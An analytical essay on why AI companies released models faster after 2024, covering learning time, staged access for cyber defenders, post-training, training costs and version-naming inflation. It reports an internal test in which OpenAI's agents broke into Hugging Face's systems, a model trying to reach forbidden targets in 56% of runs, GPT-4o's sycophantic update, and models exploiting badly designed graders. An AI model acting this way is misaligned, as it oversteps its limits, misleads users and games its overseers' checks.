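However, a company can learn a great deal about a model without releasing it, and much of what OpenAI learned did not come from public use. It found many of the jailbreaks by running automated attacks on its own models. It also learned from an internal test in which its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then built a test that gave models similar opportunities to misbehave. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to reach forbidden targets in 56% of runs, and Astra never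 did.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

If a company releases models in order to learn from them, the next release should wait until the lesson is available. Let *L* be the learning time: the number of days it takes to notice a fault, find its cause and build the correction into a new model. When the release interval *T* is at least as long as *L*, every model can benefit from experience with the one before. When *T* is shorter, the number of models that come out too early to benefit is

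⌈*L*/*T*⌉ − 1,

where the brackets mean rounding up. If *L* is 60 days and *T* is 25, for example, the models released on days 25 and 50 come too soon, and the one on day 75 is the first that can include the correction.

OpenAI's April 25, 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, gives some idea of how long *L* is. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Complaints spread quickly, and VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes reports that the model supported delusions and destructive ideas.

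On April 28 OpenAI began to restore an earlier version of GPT-4o. By the next day it had finished for free users, and Altman said he hoped to finish for paying users within hours, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025). The company published a detailed account on May 2. Part of the cause was that training had given too much weight to users' thumbs-up clicks, as The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) explains. Users may well click thumbs-up when a model flatters them, so reinforcement learning can teach it to flatter more.

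OpenAI therefore needed three days to notice the fault and start undoing it, and seven to publish a diagnosis. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company promised to change its core training techniques and the model's standing instructions, and to build more safeguards for honesty. It also planned to let more users test models and comment before launch. These permanent fixes were slower, so seven days is a minimum for *L*.

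The episode supports the claim that use reveals faults that tests miss, because OpenAI admitted that it had not caught the problem before launch. But the fault was common enough to find without hundreds of millions of users, and a test that measured flattery would probably have caught it. Flattery is also unusually easy to notice. OpenAI listed emotional over-reliance among its concerns about the update, and a dependence that develops over months will not show up in three days, however many people use the model.

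Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, notes that ChatGPT's version of GPT-4o had received five major updates since its launch in May 2024. The updates therefore came about ten weeks apart on average, which gave OpenAI time to learn between them.

OpenAI's launches since Astra have been much closer together. The intervals were 19, 7, 27 and 22 days, based on OpenAI's list of releases and the launch of GPT-6.2 on November 17. All four are long enough if *L* is a week, but none is if it is a month. The seven-day interval was between GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol. OpenAI took that long just to explain the GPT-4o fault, so it is very unlikely that the company found a fault in GPT-6 Sol through public use, corrected it in training, tested the result and launched it in a week.

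Defenders of the policy can reply that GPT-6.1 Sol did not introduce a new level of capability. OpenAI described it as nearly as capable as Astra at one-fifth of the price, and Astra had been out for 26 days. If what matters is how long the public has had a given level of capability, a cheaper model at that level needs no separate learning period.

A more general reply is that a company can learn from several models at once. With capability rising at rate *r*, the newest model is ahead of the newest one whose lessons the company has absorbed by

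*rT*⌈*L*/*T*⌉.

This gap is always at least *rL* and less than *r*(*L* + *T*). Shortening the interval therefore lowers the gap's upper limit, while faster progress or slower learning widens the gap. On this reasoning, a company that releases every three weeks is no more reckless than one that releases every three months, if both are advancing at the same speed.

That reply works for faults that come from new capabilities. But the GPT-4o fault arose because OpenAI misjudged how to use feedback in a routine update. It could make a similar mistake in any update, however small, so more updates mean more chances for such mistakes. The cause may be easier to find when little has changed since the last version, but users still encounter the fault before the cause is found.

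### Giving some users access first

A company can also learn from a model before most people have it. Under staged access, a small group gets the model early or gets abilities that the public version lacks. In its 2025 statement, OpenAI already listed restricting a model to trusted users as one way to handle higher risks. With Astra, the company first gave the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers. It planned to expand access through Daybreak Blue, a program for organizations that defend computer systems. Parekh names Cisco, Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks among the program's members.

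OpenAI conceded that limiting access to Astra would prevent some legitimate security work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Brockman said that tight restrictions on earlier models had slowed defenders down. OpenAI also has a commercial motive, since Fortune (2026) reports that it sees sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue. Staged access is not always the company's own idea. The Trump administration asked for GPT-5.6 to be released in stages, according to Stan's *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (2026).

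Landolt and colleagues built a mathematical model to work out how long defenders' head start should last. In it, an AI company decides when attackers get its new model. Defenders and attackers then race to patch or exploit one or more software flaws, each using the best AI model they have. The race lasts up to 48 weekly rounds. A defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, after which users take about nine weeks to install it. An attacker only has to find the flaw, or learn of it by studying a published patch, and write an exploit (code that takes advantage of the flaw). The chance that a weekly attempt at a step succeeds depends on the AI model used.

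A step that succeeds with probability *κ* each week takes 1/*κ* weeks on average. Adding up these average times for all the steps, using the paper's probabilities for two of Anthropic's models, shows why a head start helps.

| AI models in use | Defender ships a patch | Attacker has an exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides have Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.2 weeks | 11.7 weeks |
| Both sides have Claude Mythos Preview | 10.2 weeks | 7.1 weeks |
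| Defender has Mythos Preview, attacker has Opus 4.6 | 10.2 weeks | 11.7 weeks |

*Average time for one flaw, leaving out the attacker's option of studying a patch.*

Attackers finish first whenever both sides have the same model, and a better model increases their lead. Defenders finish first only if they alone have the new model. The full calculation, which includes patch-studying and slow installation, gives a similar result. When both sides moved from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview at the same time, the frequency of attacks rose from 0.27 to 0.34 and defenders ended up barely better off. This counts against the idea that gradual release gives society time to adapt, because defenders in this calculation gain almost nothing from a series of small steps if attackers take each step at the same time.

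Landolt and colleagues modeled a company that wants defenders to do well but incurs a fixed penalty for every week it keeps a new AI model from the public. They compared immediate public release, head starts of every length for defenders, and withholding the AI model from everyone. They repeated the calculation 150 times for each new AI model, varying the probabilities.

| New model (previous model) | Median best head start | Range of middle 80% | Runs in which a head start was best |
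|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini (GPT-4o) | 25 weeks | 8–36 | 87% |
| Opus 4.5 (o4-mini) | 19 weeks | 9–25 | 85% |
| Opus 4.6 (Opus 4.5) | 11 weeks | 2–15 | 80% |
| Mythos Preview (Opus 4.6) | 12 weeks | 9–15 | 95% |

*Results for a race over a single flaw.*

The best head start for Mythos Preview doubles to 24 weeks when there are two flaws instead of one. This head start lowers the frequency of attacks to 0.27, compared with 0.34 under immediate public release. Anthropic did give selected organizations early access to Mythos Preview. Mozilla used it to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox before the public release, about ten times as many as with Opus 4.6.

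The number of weeks is less reliable than the general case for a head start. The probabilities came from another AI model, GPT-5.1, which played five kinds of security expert and made estimates from benchmark results. Landolt and colleagues had no data on what a delay costs a company, so they chose a value from the range in which a limited head start came out best in an invented example. Competition makes delay more expensive, which shortens the best head start. The analysis also covers only one release by one company, leaving competition and repeated releases to future work. If a rival releases an equally good model to the public during the head start, attackers catch up at once.

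Giving defenders early access to a model delays its public release but does not require a company to release fewer models. A company could release a model every eight weeks and give defenders each one twelve weeks early, with two models sometimes in early access at once. Staged access is therefore compatible with the current pace of releases, but it does not explain why the pace increased.

### Why the pace changed after 2024

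OpenAI staged the release of GPT-2 in 2019 and published its general argument for this approach in 2023, but the time between its releases fell sharply only after 2024. An unchanged policy cannot explain that fall on its own. Anthropic's release interval fell even further over the same period, though it had published no such policy.

Growth in the number of users can explain only part of the increase in releases. ChatGPT's audience grew from 500 million weekly users in April 2025 to about a billion in 2026, and a company with more users notices rare faults sooner, so releases could have become more frequent even if the policy stayed the same. But more users do not help engineers find the cause of a fault or retrain a model, and 500 million were already enough to expose most faults quickly.

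A stronger reply is that the policy concerns the size of the step in capability between releases. To keep each step at a fixed size *s* while capability rises at rate *r* per day, a company has to release a model every *s*/*r* days. If progress becomes twice as fast, the interval must halve. The same policy would then lead to faster releases after 2024. This can be tested with benchmark scores, which should have improved by about the same amount from one release to the next while the intervals shrank. But in its statements from 2023, 2025 and 2026, OpenAI sets no target for the size of a step or the time between releases.

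Without such a target, almost any schedule can count as iterative, including the three-month stages of GPT-2, the six-month hold on GPT-4, and two versions of Sol a week apart. If all of these are consistent with the policy, it does not predict any particular interval.

Defenders of the deliberate-policy explanation can answer that it predicts how a company behaves between releases. A company that releases models to learn from them should withdraw a faulty one quickly, improve its safeguards from one launch to the next, and wait longer when a problem is serious. OpenAI has done all three. It withdrew the GPT-4o update within days. It also delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its protections, including a two-week pause in some training.

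In these examples, though, OpenAI slowed or reversed a release, and the policy also has to explain why there are more releases. The best example of an extra release made to learn is ChatGPT in 2022, which gave OpenAI practice at running a large service before GPT-4. By contrast, OpenAI promoted its autumn 2026 point releases, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra, on price and on fast computer use at scale, respectively. These are reasons for customers to buy the models and give little indication of what OpenAI hoped to learn from them.

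## The case that post-training and cheaper updates made frequent releases possible

A company can release a better model every month only if it has one ready every month, whatever its rivals do or its release policy allows. Until about 2024, a much better flagship usually required pretraining a larger base model. Companies have since learned to get far more out of an existing base model through post-training. They also need less computing power to reach a given level of ability, and AI systems do a growing share of the engineering. On this view, releases became more frequent because these changes weakened the technical limits that had kept them months apart.

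### What an update can reuse

A company that builds a new base model has to repeat nearly every stage of development. If it updates an existing one instead, it can skip the longest stage.

| Stage | New base model | Update to an existing base model |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Gather and filter a huge body of text | Write new tasks, graders and sample answers |
| Pretraining | A run that can last months | None, or a short extra run on newer text |
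| Post-training | Start from the raw base model | Continue from a saved checkpoint, or repeat with better tasks |
| Evaluation | Test abilities, behavior and safeguards | The same tests |
| Serving | Adapt software and chips to the new network | Keep the existing setup if the network's size and design are unchanged |

Running a finished model for users, called serving, can take a lot of work. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026), the company had to rethink its whole serving system to make GPT-5.5 respond as fast as GPT-5.4. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, analyzed weeks of traffic and wrote new rules for dividing requests among processor cores, which made the system generate text more than 20% faster. A later update with the same network design can reuse all of this work.

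Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that most language models once used about a hundred times as much computing power for pretraining as for post-training. For GPT-4.5, that meant roughly $200 million for pretraining and $2 million for post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found much more productive ways to post-train reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI estimates that with these methods, $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training could match GPT-4.5. On these figures, repeating only the post-training would cost $2 million, compared with $22 million if the company also trained a new base model.

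The time saved may matter more than the money. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI built GPT-5 on a smaller base model than GPT-4.5's because post-training a larger one would have taken too long, at a time when Anthropic's models were ahead at coding. If so, competition influenced the choice of method as well as the launch date.

Shayne Longpre, who researches AI policy at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, compared the resulting updates to "patches to regular software" in Fast Company Middle East's *New AI models are losing their edge almost immediately*. Longpre said companies were releasing variants every week or two. The companies applied more reinforcement learning or fine-tuning, let the model reason for longer, or increased the amount of text it could consider at once.

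Comparing post-training updates to software patches is right about speed but misleading about risk. A patch changes selected lines of code, and engineers can often predict which functions it will affect. Further training changes numbers throughout the network, so an update meant to improve coding may also alter the model's tone or its willingness to help with something dangerous. The OpenAI update that made GPT-4o flatter users was a routine one. A company that skips pretraining therefore still has to test the whole model.

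### How one training run yields several models

Reinforcement learning proceeds in rounds, and each round starts from the network the previous one produced. If engineers save a checkpoint on day 30, they can test and release it while training continues, and the checkpoint from day 60 can become the next release. A checkpoint from the middle of pretraining is less useful because it still needs all its post-training.

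In principle a company could release any of these checkpoints, but some are worse than earlier ones. More training on coding can weaken a model's writing, or the model may learn to exploit a badly designed grader. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese article on data that Anthropic published in December, reports that the company uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which a model practices. A scoring mistake in just one of them can make the model's behavior worse as training continues.

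Epoch AI estimated that in 2025, tripling the computing power used for post-training improved a model at least as much as tripling the computing power used for pretraining, and that companies could increase post-training computing power tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would triple about every 58 days. A company that released a model after every tripling would launch about six a year, close to OpenAI's 2025 average of one every 52 days. The match is partly luck, since a company could just as well release after every doubling or every tenfold increase. Epoch AI doubted that this growth could last much more than a year, because post-training would soon take up a large part of the total computing budget.

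Companies can also prepare several models at once. If each model takes *D* days from the start of work to launch, and the company has *n* of them in progress at evenly spaced stages, it releases one every

*D*/*n* days.

Six model projects that each take 180 days would produce a launch every 30 days if their start dates were staggered evenly. A company can therefore shorten its release interval by paying for more projects, so a short interval does not show that any model was made quickly.

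Anthropic made a related saving with its autumn launches. According to 机器之心, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and Fable 5.2 have different base models, but Anthropic post-trained them as one batch. It launched them on four dates between September 22 and November 9, so one batch of post-training accounts for four of the company's twelve launches in 2026.

### Which models share a base

OpenAI and Anthropic have recently published pretraining losses, which give some clues about which releases share a base model. Pretraining loss measures how well a base model predicts text. As Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, researchers calculate it by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next in a passage, then averaging the results. A loss of 0.904 corresponds to a typical probability of about 40%, and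 a loss of 0.761 to about 47%, so lower is better.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that reinforcement learning comes after pretraining and does not affect the pretraining loss. If two releases have clearly different losses, the company must have done more pretraining between them. Equal losses are weaker evidence that the releases share a base model, because two separate base models can happen to predict text equally well.

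| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

*Figures from 机器之心. The two companies' losses are not comparable with each other. The capability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.*

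OpenAI's score rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, though the base model's loss barely changed. GPT-4.5 had a better base model than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Three versions of Claude Sonnet, released between June 2024 and February 2025, show the same pattern on a smaller scale. These figures are the strongest evidence that post-training alone can improve a model enough to justify a new release.

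It is harder to tell which models in the GPT-5 series reused older pretraining. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5* implies that every version from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 did. *Five Models in Three Months* (Wondrasek, 2026) repeats the claim and calls the versions in between incremental updates. The Next Web gives no source for the claim, and OpenAI's description of GPT-5.5 does not mention it.

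GPT-5.5 probably did have a new base model. OpenAI designed it together with the NVIDIA systems that trained and served it, which would be difficult with an existing network. It cost twice as much per token as GPT-5.4, which suggests a larger network. Its knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training text ends, was December 1, 2025, compared with August 31 for GPT-5.4.

The word "first" is more doubtful. The knowledge cutoff had already moved once, from September 30, 2024 for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 to August 31, 2025 for GPT-5.2, and stayed there for GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4. That alone does not prove that GPT-5.2 had a new base model, because a company can train an old base model further on recent text.

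The loss data raise a similar doubt about GPT-5.3. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published losses for the company's models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by the blogger thezvi (2026), finds little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 on his chart, then steady improvement beginning with GPT-5.3. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) places the turning point in February 2026, two months before GPT-5.5. The loss then began falling about seven times as fast, by 0.156 a year instead of 0.022.

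OpenAI therefore seems to have improved its pretraining before GPT-5.5, either with a new base model or by extending an old one. But the measurements have weaknesses. OpenAI tested the models on a small sample of its own code, and thezvi mentions a concern that the figures may not account for a change in how the models divide text into tokens. Most likely, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 shared a base, GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 were close relatives, and GPT-5.5 had a new base. If so, OpenAI produced six numbered versions in under nine months from about three base models.

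A new base model may score only slightly higher than its predecessor on some tests. On SWE-Bench Pro, a test of real programming problems, GPT-5.5 scored 58.6% and GPT-5.4 scored 57.7%. Its lead was larger on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests command-line work, where it scored 82.7% against 75.1%. Heavy post-training can bring an older base close to what a newer base achieves at first, so a company can switch bases without an obvious break in its series of releases.

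The Claude models of 2026 are mixed evidence for the idea that companies mostly update old bases. From Fable 5 to the point release Fable 5.1, the loss fell only from 0.250 to 0.248 while the capability score rose by 4.7 points, so post-training probably accounts for most of the gain. Fable 5.2, also a point release, raised the score by a similar 4.8 points, but its loss was 0.237, which suggests a new base or much more pretraining. Opus 5.5, launched three weeks after Fable 5.1, had a loss of 0.243, so it too appears to have had newer pretraining.

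Post-training explains the faster releases of 2025 better than those of 2026, because in 2026 both companies also improved their base models much faster than before. The technical explanation could still account for this if pretraining also became cheaper and easier to repeat.

### How much cheaper training has become

According to 机器之心, Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations each, and many with far fewer. These include some models that were the most capable available when they came out. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the total includes post-training as well as pretraining. Vladimir Nesov replied that Fable and Mythos could still have used more, since the claim covers only "most" of the models. That possibility matters because the Fable tier supplied half of Anthropic's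 additional launches in 2026.

A training run of 10²⁶ operations is large but need not take long. An NVIDIA H100-class chip can do roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training. At that speed, 100,000 chips would finish the run in 29 days. Preparing the data and running preliminary experiments can take much longer, but computing time alone no longer has to keep new base models many months apart.

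Better algorithms account for much of the saving. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that training algorithms become about six times more efficient each year, which halves the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of ability every 141 days. Kaplan also attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms, but still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since companies also need it for experiments and for producing training data.

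Total spending on research has kept rising as a result. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024 and $9 billion in 2025. Between those years, the company's mean release interval fell from 103 days to 52, or from about 3.5 launches a year to 7. Spending per launch therefore fell only slightly, from about $1.4 billion to $1.3 billion, though each launch brought more capability than before. The estimates are uncertain, and some of the money went to work unrelated to flagship models. Still, they suggest that OpenAI doubled its launches mainly by nearly doubling its research budget.

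### AI systems that help build their successors

Preparing a release may also take less staff time than before. In an October 2026 securities filing, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September, and that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. But code volume is a poor measure of progress, because an engineer can produce a lot of code without bringing a release closer. Even if writing code once took half the time needed to prepare a model, making it 45 times as fast would shorten the total by only 49%, because the other half would take as long as before.

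Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes a more direct measure, the share of AI research and development that AI performs. 新智元 reports that Claude could lead under 1% of this work in February 2026, 12% in May, 22% in July and 26% in August. People still supervised the work. Anthropic based the estimate on ratings from its own models, so Claude was in effect rating its own contribution. The company plans to let outside evaluators monitor measures like this one. At OpenAI, AI agents had worked 3.1 times as many eight-hour days as human researchers by mid-August, but an agent may achieve much more or much less in a day than a person does.

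The timing limits how much of the acceleration AI-led research can explain. Anthropic's mean interval between releases had already halved in 2025, before Claude led 1% of the work. In 2026 Anthropic launched a model every 29 days on average from February through June, and every 22 days from July until Fable 5.2 in November. AI may have helped with that modest reduction, and work that Claude led in August may show up in later models. Simpler AI help with coding could also have saved time in 2025, when people still directed the research.

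Mollick argued that using AI to build AI should speed up releases, which prompted SwiftAlerts to chart the release dates. He compared companies instead of months, and in June 2026 he saw the effect only at Anthropic and OpenAI. SwiftAlerts describes how it could work. Anthropic's engineers use Claude Code, the company's coding tool, to write the training and testing software for the next Claude, and OpenAI uses Codex in the same way. The model learns nothing between versions, but each release gives the engineers better tools for making the next one.

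Sceptics reply that larger budgets and more staff would produce the same pattern. SwiftAlerts cites two hires from June 2026 as support for Mollick. Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the network design behind modern language models, joined OpenAI, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper left Google DeepMind for Anthropic. But these hires support the sceptics at least as well, since companies that attract the best researchers should speed up regardless of their tools. OpenAI's nearly constant spending per launch also supports the sceptics.

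The comparison between companies is weak in any case. Google has its own coding models, but its releases have not sped up steadily, so having such models is not enough to make releases more frequent. A better test would compare how many releases each company makes per researcher and per dollar, before and after its staff began relying on AI, but no company has published those figures.

### Costs that may not fall

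Safety evaluation depends partly on people outside the company, and cheaper training does not always let them work faster. Before launching GPT-5.5, OpenAI had internal and external testers try to make it misbehave, ran extra tests of its biology and cybersecurity skills, and collected feedback from nearly 200 partners. It launched the model in ChatGPT and Codex first and added developer access a day later because that access required different safeguards.

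Costs like these limit how much a company gains from cheaper training. In the formula for the best release interval, *T* = √(2*F*/*c*), *F* here includes both training and everything else a launch requires. If training were the only cost, cutting it from $22 million to $2 million would shorten the best interval by a factor of 3.3. With another $20 million of testing and launch costs, *F* would fall only from $42 million to $22 million, and the interval would shorten by a factor of only 1.4.

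New models also create work for customers. Wondrasek estimates that a small team with one AI application needs two to four days of an engineer's time for each new model to repeat its tests, check connected systems, adjust its prompts (the written instructions it gives the model) and update its documentation. Wondrasek writes for SoftwareSeni, which sells software development services and has an interest in making the work look heavy. By Wondrasek's estimate, a team that adopted all 14 flagship models that 新智元 counted from Anthropic and OpenAI up to September 22 would have spent 28 to 56 days of an engineer's time on them.

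Some of this work is hard to avoid. 新智元 reports that Opus 5.5 returns an error when a request turns off thinking mode. The default effort setting also dropped from high to medium, which changes the cost and quality of answers unless the customer sets it explicitly.

The effort can pay off for large customers. In a demonstration by an Anthropic employee, handling a support ticket cost 2.45 cents with a prompt written for Opus 4.8, 2.02 cents with the same prompt on Opus 5.5, and 1.83 cents after an Anthropic tool revised the prompt. If three days of engineering cost $2,400, a team saving 0.62 cents per ticket would have to process about 390,000 tickets to break even. A team with fewer tickets might do better to skip that release, but it cannot keep a model indefinitely. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-5.5 in April and scheduled its removal from ChatGPT and Codex for October 14.

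Customers pay the cost of migrating to a new model, so an AI company has little reason to include that cost in *F*. The company may therefore release models more often than its customers would choose, even when each release is an improvement.

### Why companies do not save up their gains

Cheap updates make frequent releases possible, but they do not give a company a reason to make them. It could instead run reinforcement learning for a year and then launch one much better model. In the formula, if the company lost nothing by waiting, *c* would be zero and the best interval would be infinitely long, however small *F* became. The technical explanation is therefore incomplete without a motive, which can come from rivals, from customers willing to pay for a better product now, or from a wish to learn from each release.

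Anthropic holds back some of its gains. 机器之心 reports that an internal model from September 2026 scored 181.8 on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index. When Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November, with a score of 179.4, it already had that stronger model and another internal model that scored 186.3. The internal models may have been too expensive to serve widely or may still have needed safety work, but a model's release date clearly depends on more than when its training finishes.

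The order of events is the best evidence that technical change mattered. Companies were already competing hard in 2024, when flagship releases at OpenAI and Anthropic were still more than 100 days apart. More productive post-training arrived around September of that year, and both companies' intervals roughly halved in 2025. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* also links the faster rise in benchmark scores since 2024 to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. But Google had access to the same methods and still scrapped its early candidates for Gemini 3.5 Pro.

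## Version names and how much each release improves

Google scrapped those candidates, but a company can also ship a modest improvement, either as a quiet update to an existing model or as a new version with its own number and launch. Version-naming inflation would mean that companies now choose the second option more often, so release counts rise even though engineers produce no more improvements than before.

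钛媒体, which complained in November of "release inflation", argues that launches have become more alike and that ordinary users notice the upgrades less and less. Its clearest example is Gemini 4. By its account, Google released Gemini 4 Argon at the end of September 2026, Carbon in October, and Hydrogen and Neon in November. The names come from the periodic table but don't follow its order (argon is element 18, carbon 6, hydrogen 1 and neon 10), so customers can't tell from them which model is newer or how much has changed.

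### Updates with and without a new number

Epoch AI publishes a table of dated scores on its Capabilities Index that runs to mid-August 2026. The table includes many updates that kept an old name, so readers can compare those from earlier years with the numbered updates of 2026.

| Update | Date | Change in score | New version number? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (June version) | June 2023 | −4.3 | No |
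| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (second version) | October 2024 | +4.3 | No |
| GPT-4o (November version) | November 2024 | +0.3 | No |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | −0.4 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | +5.0 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | +1.0 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | +1.8 | Yes |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | July 2026 | −0.3 | Yes |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | August 2026 | +5.9 | No |

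*Change from the previous version of the same model, in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index.*

Anthropic kept the name Claude 3.5 Sonnet for an update that gained 4.3 points, but gave Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 their own numbers for a combined gain of 2.8 points. Under the naming practice of 2024, both could have been released as dated versions of Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 itself gained 5 points, which would have justified a new number in any year.

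Single steps this small are hard to measure. Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval runs from 153.3 to 156.6 for Opus 4.6 and from 154.1 to 157.7 for Opus 4.7, so the index can't establish that the later model is better. The second Claude 3.5 Sonnet's gain could be anywhere from roughly zero to almost 9 points. Anthropic's internal version of the index puts that gain at 2.9 points, still more than Opus 4.7 or 4.8 gained on Epoch AI's version.

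The change in naming is clearest in Google's cheaper Flash line. Between April and September 2025, Google issued four versions under the name Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the score rose by 2.5 points from the first to the last. Between May and September 2026, it issued Gemini 3.5, 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash. The score rose by 2.7 points from 3.5 to 3.7, the last version in Epoch AI's table. A list of model names therefore shows one model for the first period and four for the second, though Google shipped four versions in each. Versions also came somewhat faster in the second period, every 35 days on average instead of every 54.

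DeepSeek's V4 Pro gained 5.9 points between April and August 2026, more than any other update in the table, but the company only added a date stamp to the name. Companies name their releases so differently that a version number doesn't mean the same thing across the industry.

A new version number can also mark improvements that a capability index does not measure. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the new models generate text up to 30% faster than version 5.1, cost less, and communicate more clearly. Customers may care more about those changes than about benchmark points. Even a large lead in ability can be hard to notice in ordinary use. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) recommends Fable 5.2 for difficult, complex or long tasks, but judges that for most purposes it is not appreciably better than the cheaper Opus 5.5.

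Counting model names can overstate the number of releases. Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are one model in "two wrappers", as Parekh puts it, so versions 5.1 and 5.2 produced four names but only two launches. Counting launch dates avoids this error. Companies can also skip version numbers. 钛媒体 reports that OpenAI stopped GPT-6.1 Astra before its planned October launch and released a reworked model as GPT-6.2 Astra, so the step from 6 to 6.2 was one public release.

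### OpenAI's releases under loose and strict rules

Recounting OpenAI's launches from the same table under three rules shows how much the total depends on the rule. The loose rule counts every date on which OpenAI released a language model or a dated version of one. The second rule counts only launches that introduced a new name, not dated versions. The strict rule counts a launch only if it raised OpenAI's best score by at least 3 points since the last launch that qualified.

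| Rule | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (to August 13) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose: any model or dated version | 8 launches, 46 days | 10 launches, 37 days | 6 launches, 38 days |
| New names only | 4 launches, 92 days | 10 launches, 37 days | 6 launches, 38 days |
| Strict: gain of 3 points or more | 2 launches, 183 days | 3 launches, 122 days | 2 launches, 113 days |

*OpenAI's launches in Epoch AI's table. The interval is the length of the period divided by the number of launches.*

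OpenAI launched 4 models with new names in 2024 and 10 in 2025. Under the loose rule, which also counts dated versions of existing models, the increase is only from 8 to 10, because half of the 2024 launches were dated versions of GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o. Naming could therefore explain about four of the six additional launches.

The average gain per launch shows the same pattern. OpenAI's best score rose by 16.5 points in 2024 and 12.4 in 2025. The gain per new name fell from 4.1 points to 1.2, a steeper drop than under the loose rule, where it fell from 2.1 points to 1.2.

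The two-thirds share is approximate because Epoch AI scores only some of the versions that companies ship. For example, the table has two updated versions of GPT-4o, while Willison counted five major updates to the model in ChatGPT during its first year. One of the missing updates is the April 2025 version that flattered users. Adding it would raise the loose total for 2025 to 11 and slightly reduce the share that naming can explain, but adding missing updates from 2024 would increase that share.

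Naming can explain less of the change at Anthropic. The second Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out on the same day as Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had a new name, so the loose rule and the rule for new names give the same result. Anthropic had 4 launch dates in 2024, 6 in 2025, and 7 in 2026 up to August 13. The average interval between them fell from 92 days to 61 and then to 32.

If Anthropic had treated every launch that gained less than 2 points as an unnumbered update, Opus 4.1 would drop out of the 2025 count, and Opus 4.7 and 4.8 out of the 2026 count. The intervals between launches would then be 92, 73 and 45 days, still falling by about half. Anthropic's rate rose from 4 launches a year to about 11, and without the small updates it would have risen to about 8. Naming therefore explains at most three of the seven additional launches a year.

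### How often large improvements arrive

If companies had changed only the names, large improvements would arrive no more often than before. A first test is to count large improvements under the strict rule. OpenAI had two in 2024, three in 2025 and two in the first seven and a half months of 2026, a slight increase in frequency. Anthropic had three, three and two in the same periods. From early 2024 to August 2026, Anthropic made a large improvement about every four months, while its launches overall became nearly three times as frequent.

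The pace picked up after that. Fable 5.1 in September and Fable 5.2 in November each added almost 5 points on Anthropic's own version of the index. Counting both, Anthropic made four large improvements by November 9, or one every 78 days. These counts are very small and sensitive to the fixed 3-point threshold. GPT-5 missed it by 0.06 points, and GPT-5 Pro passed it two months later.

Tunguz applied a similar threshold to the best model from any company, using a different scale, the Artificial Analysis index. Gains of 3 points or more were a median of about 3.5 months apart, with smaller steps in between. Major companies released about 20 models a month over that time, so there was one large step for roughly every 70 models. But the series covers only about nine months, enough for just two or three such gaps, so it can't show whether large steps came more slowly in earlier years.

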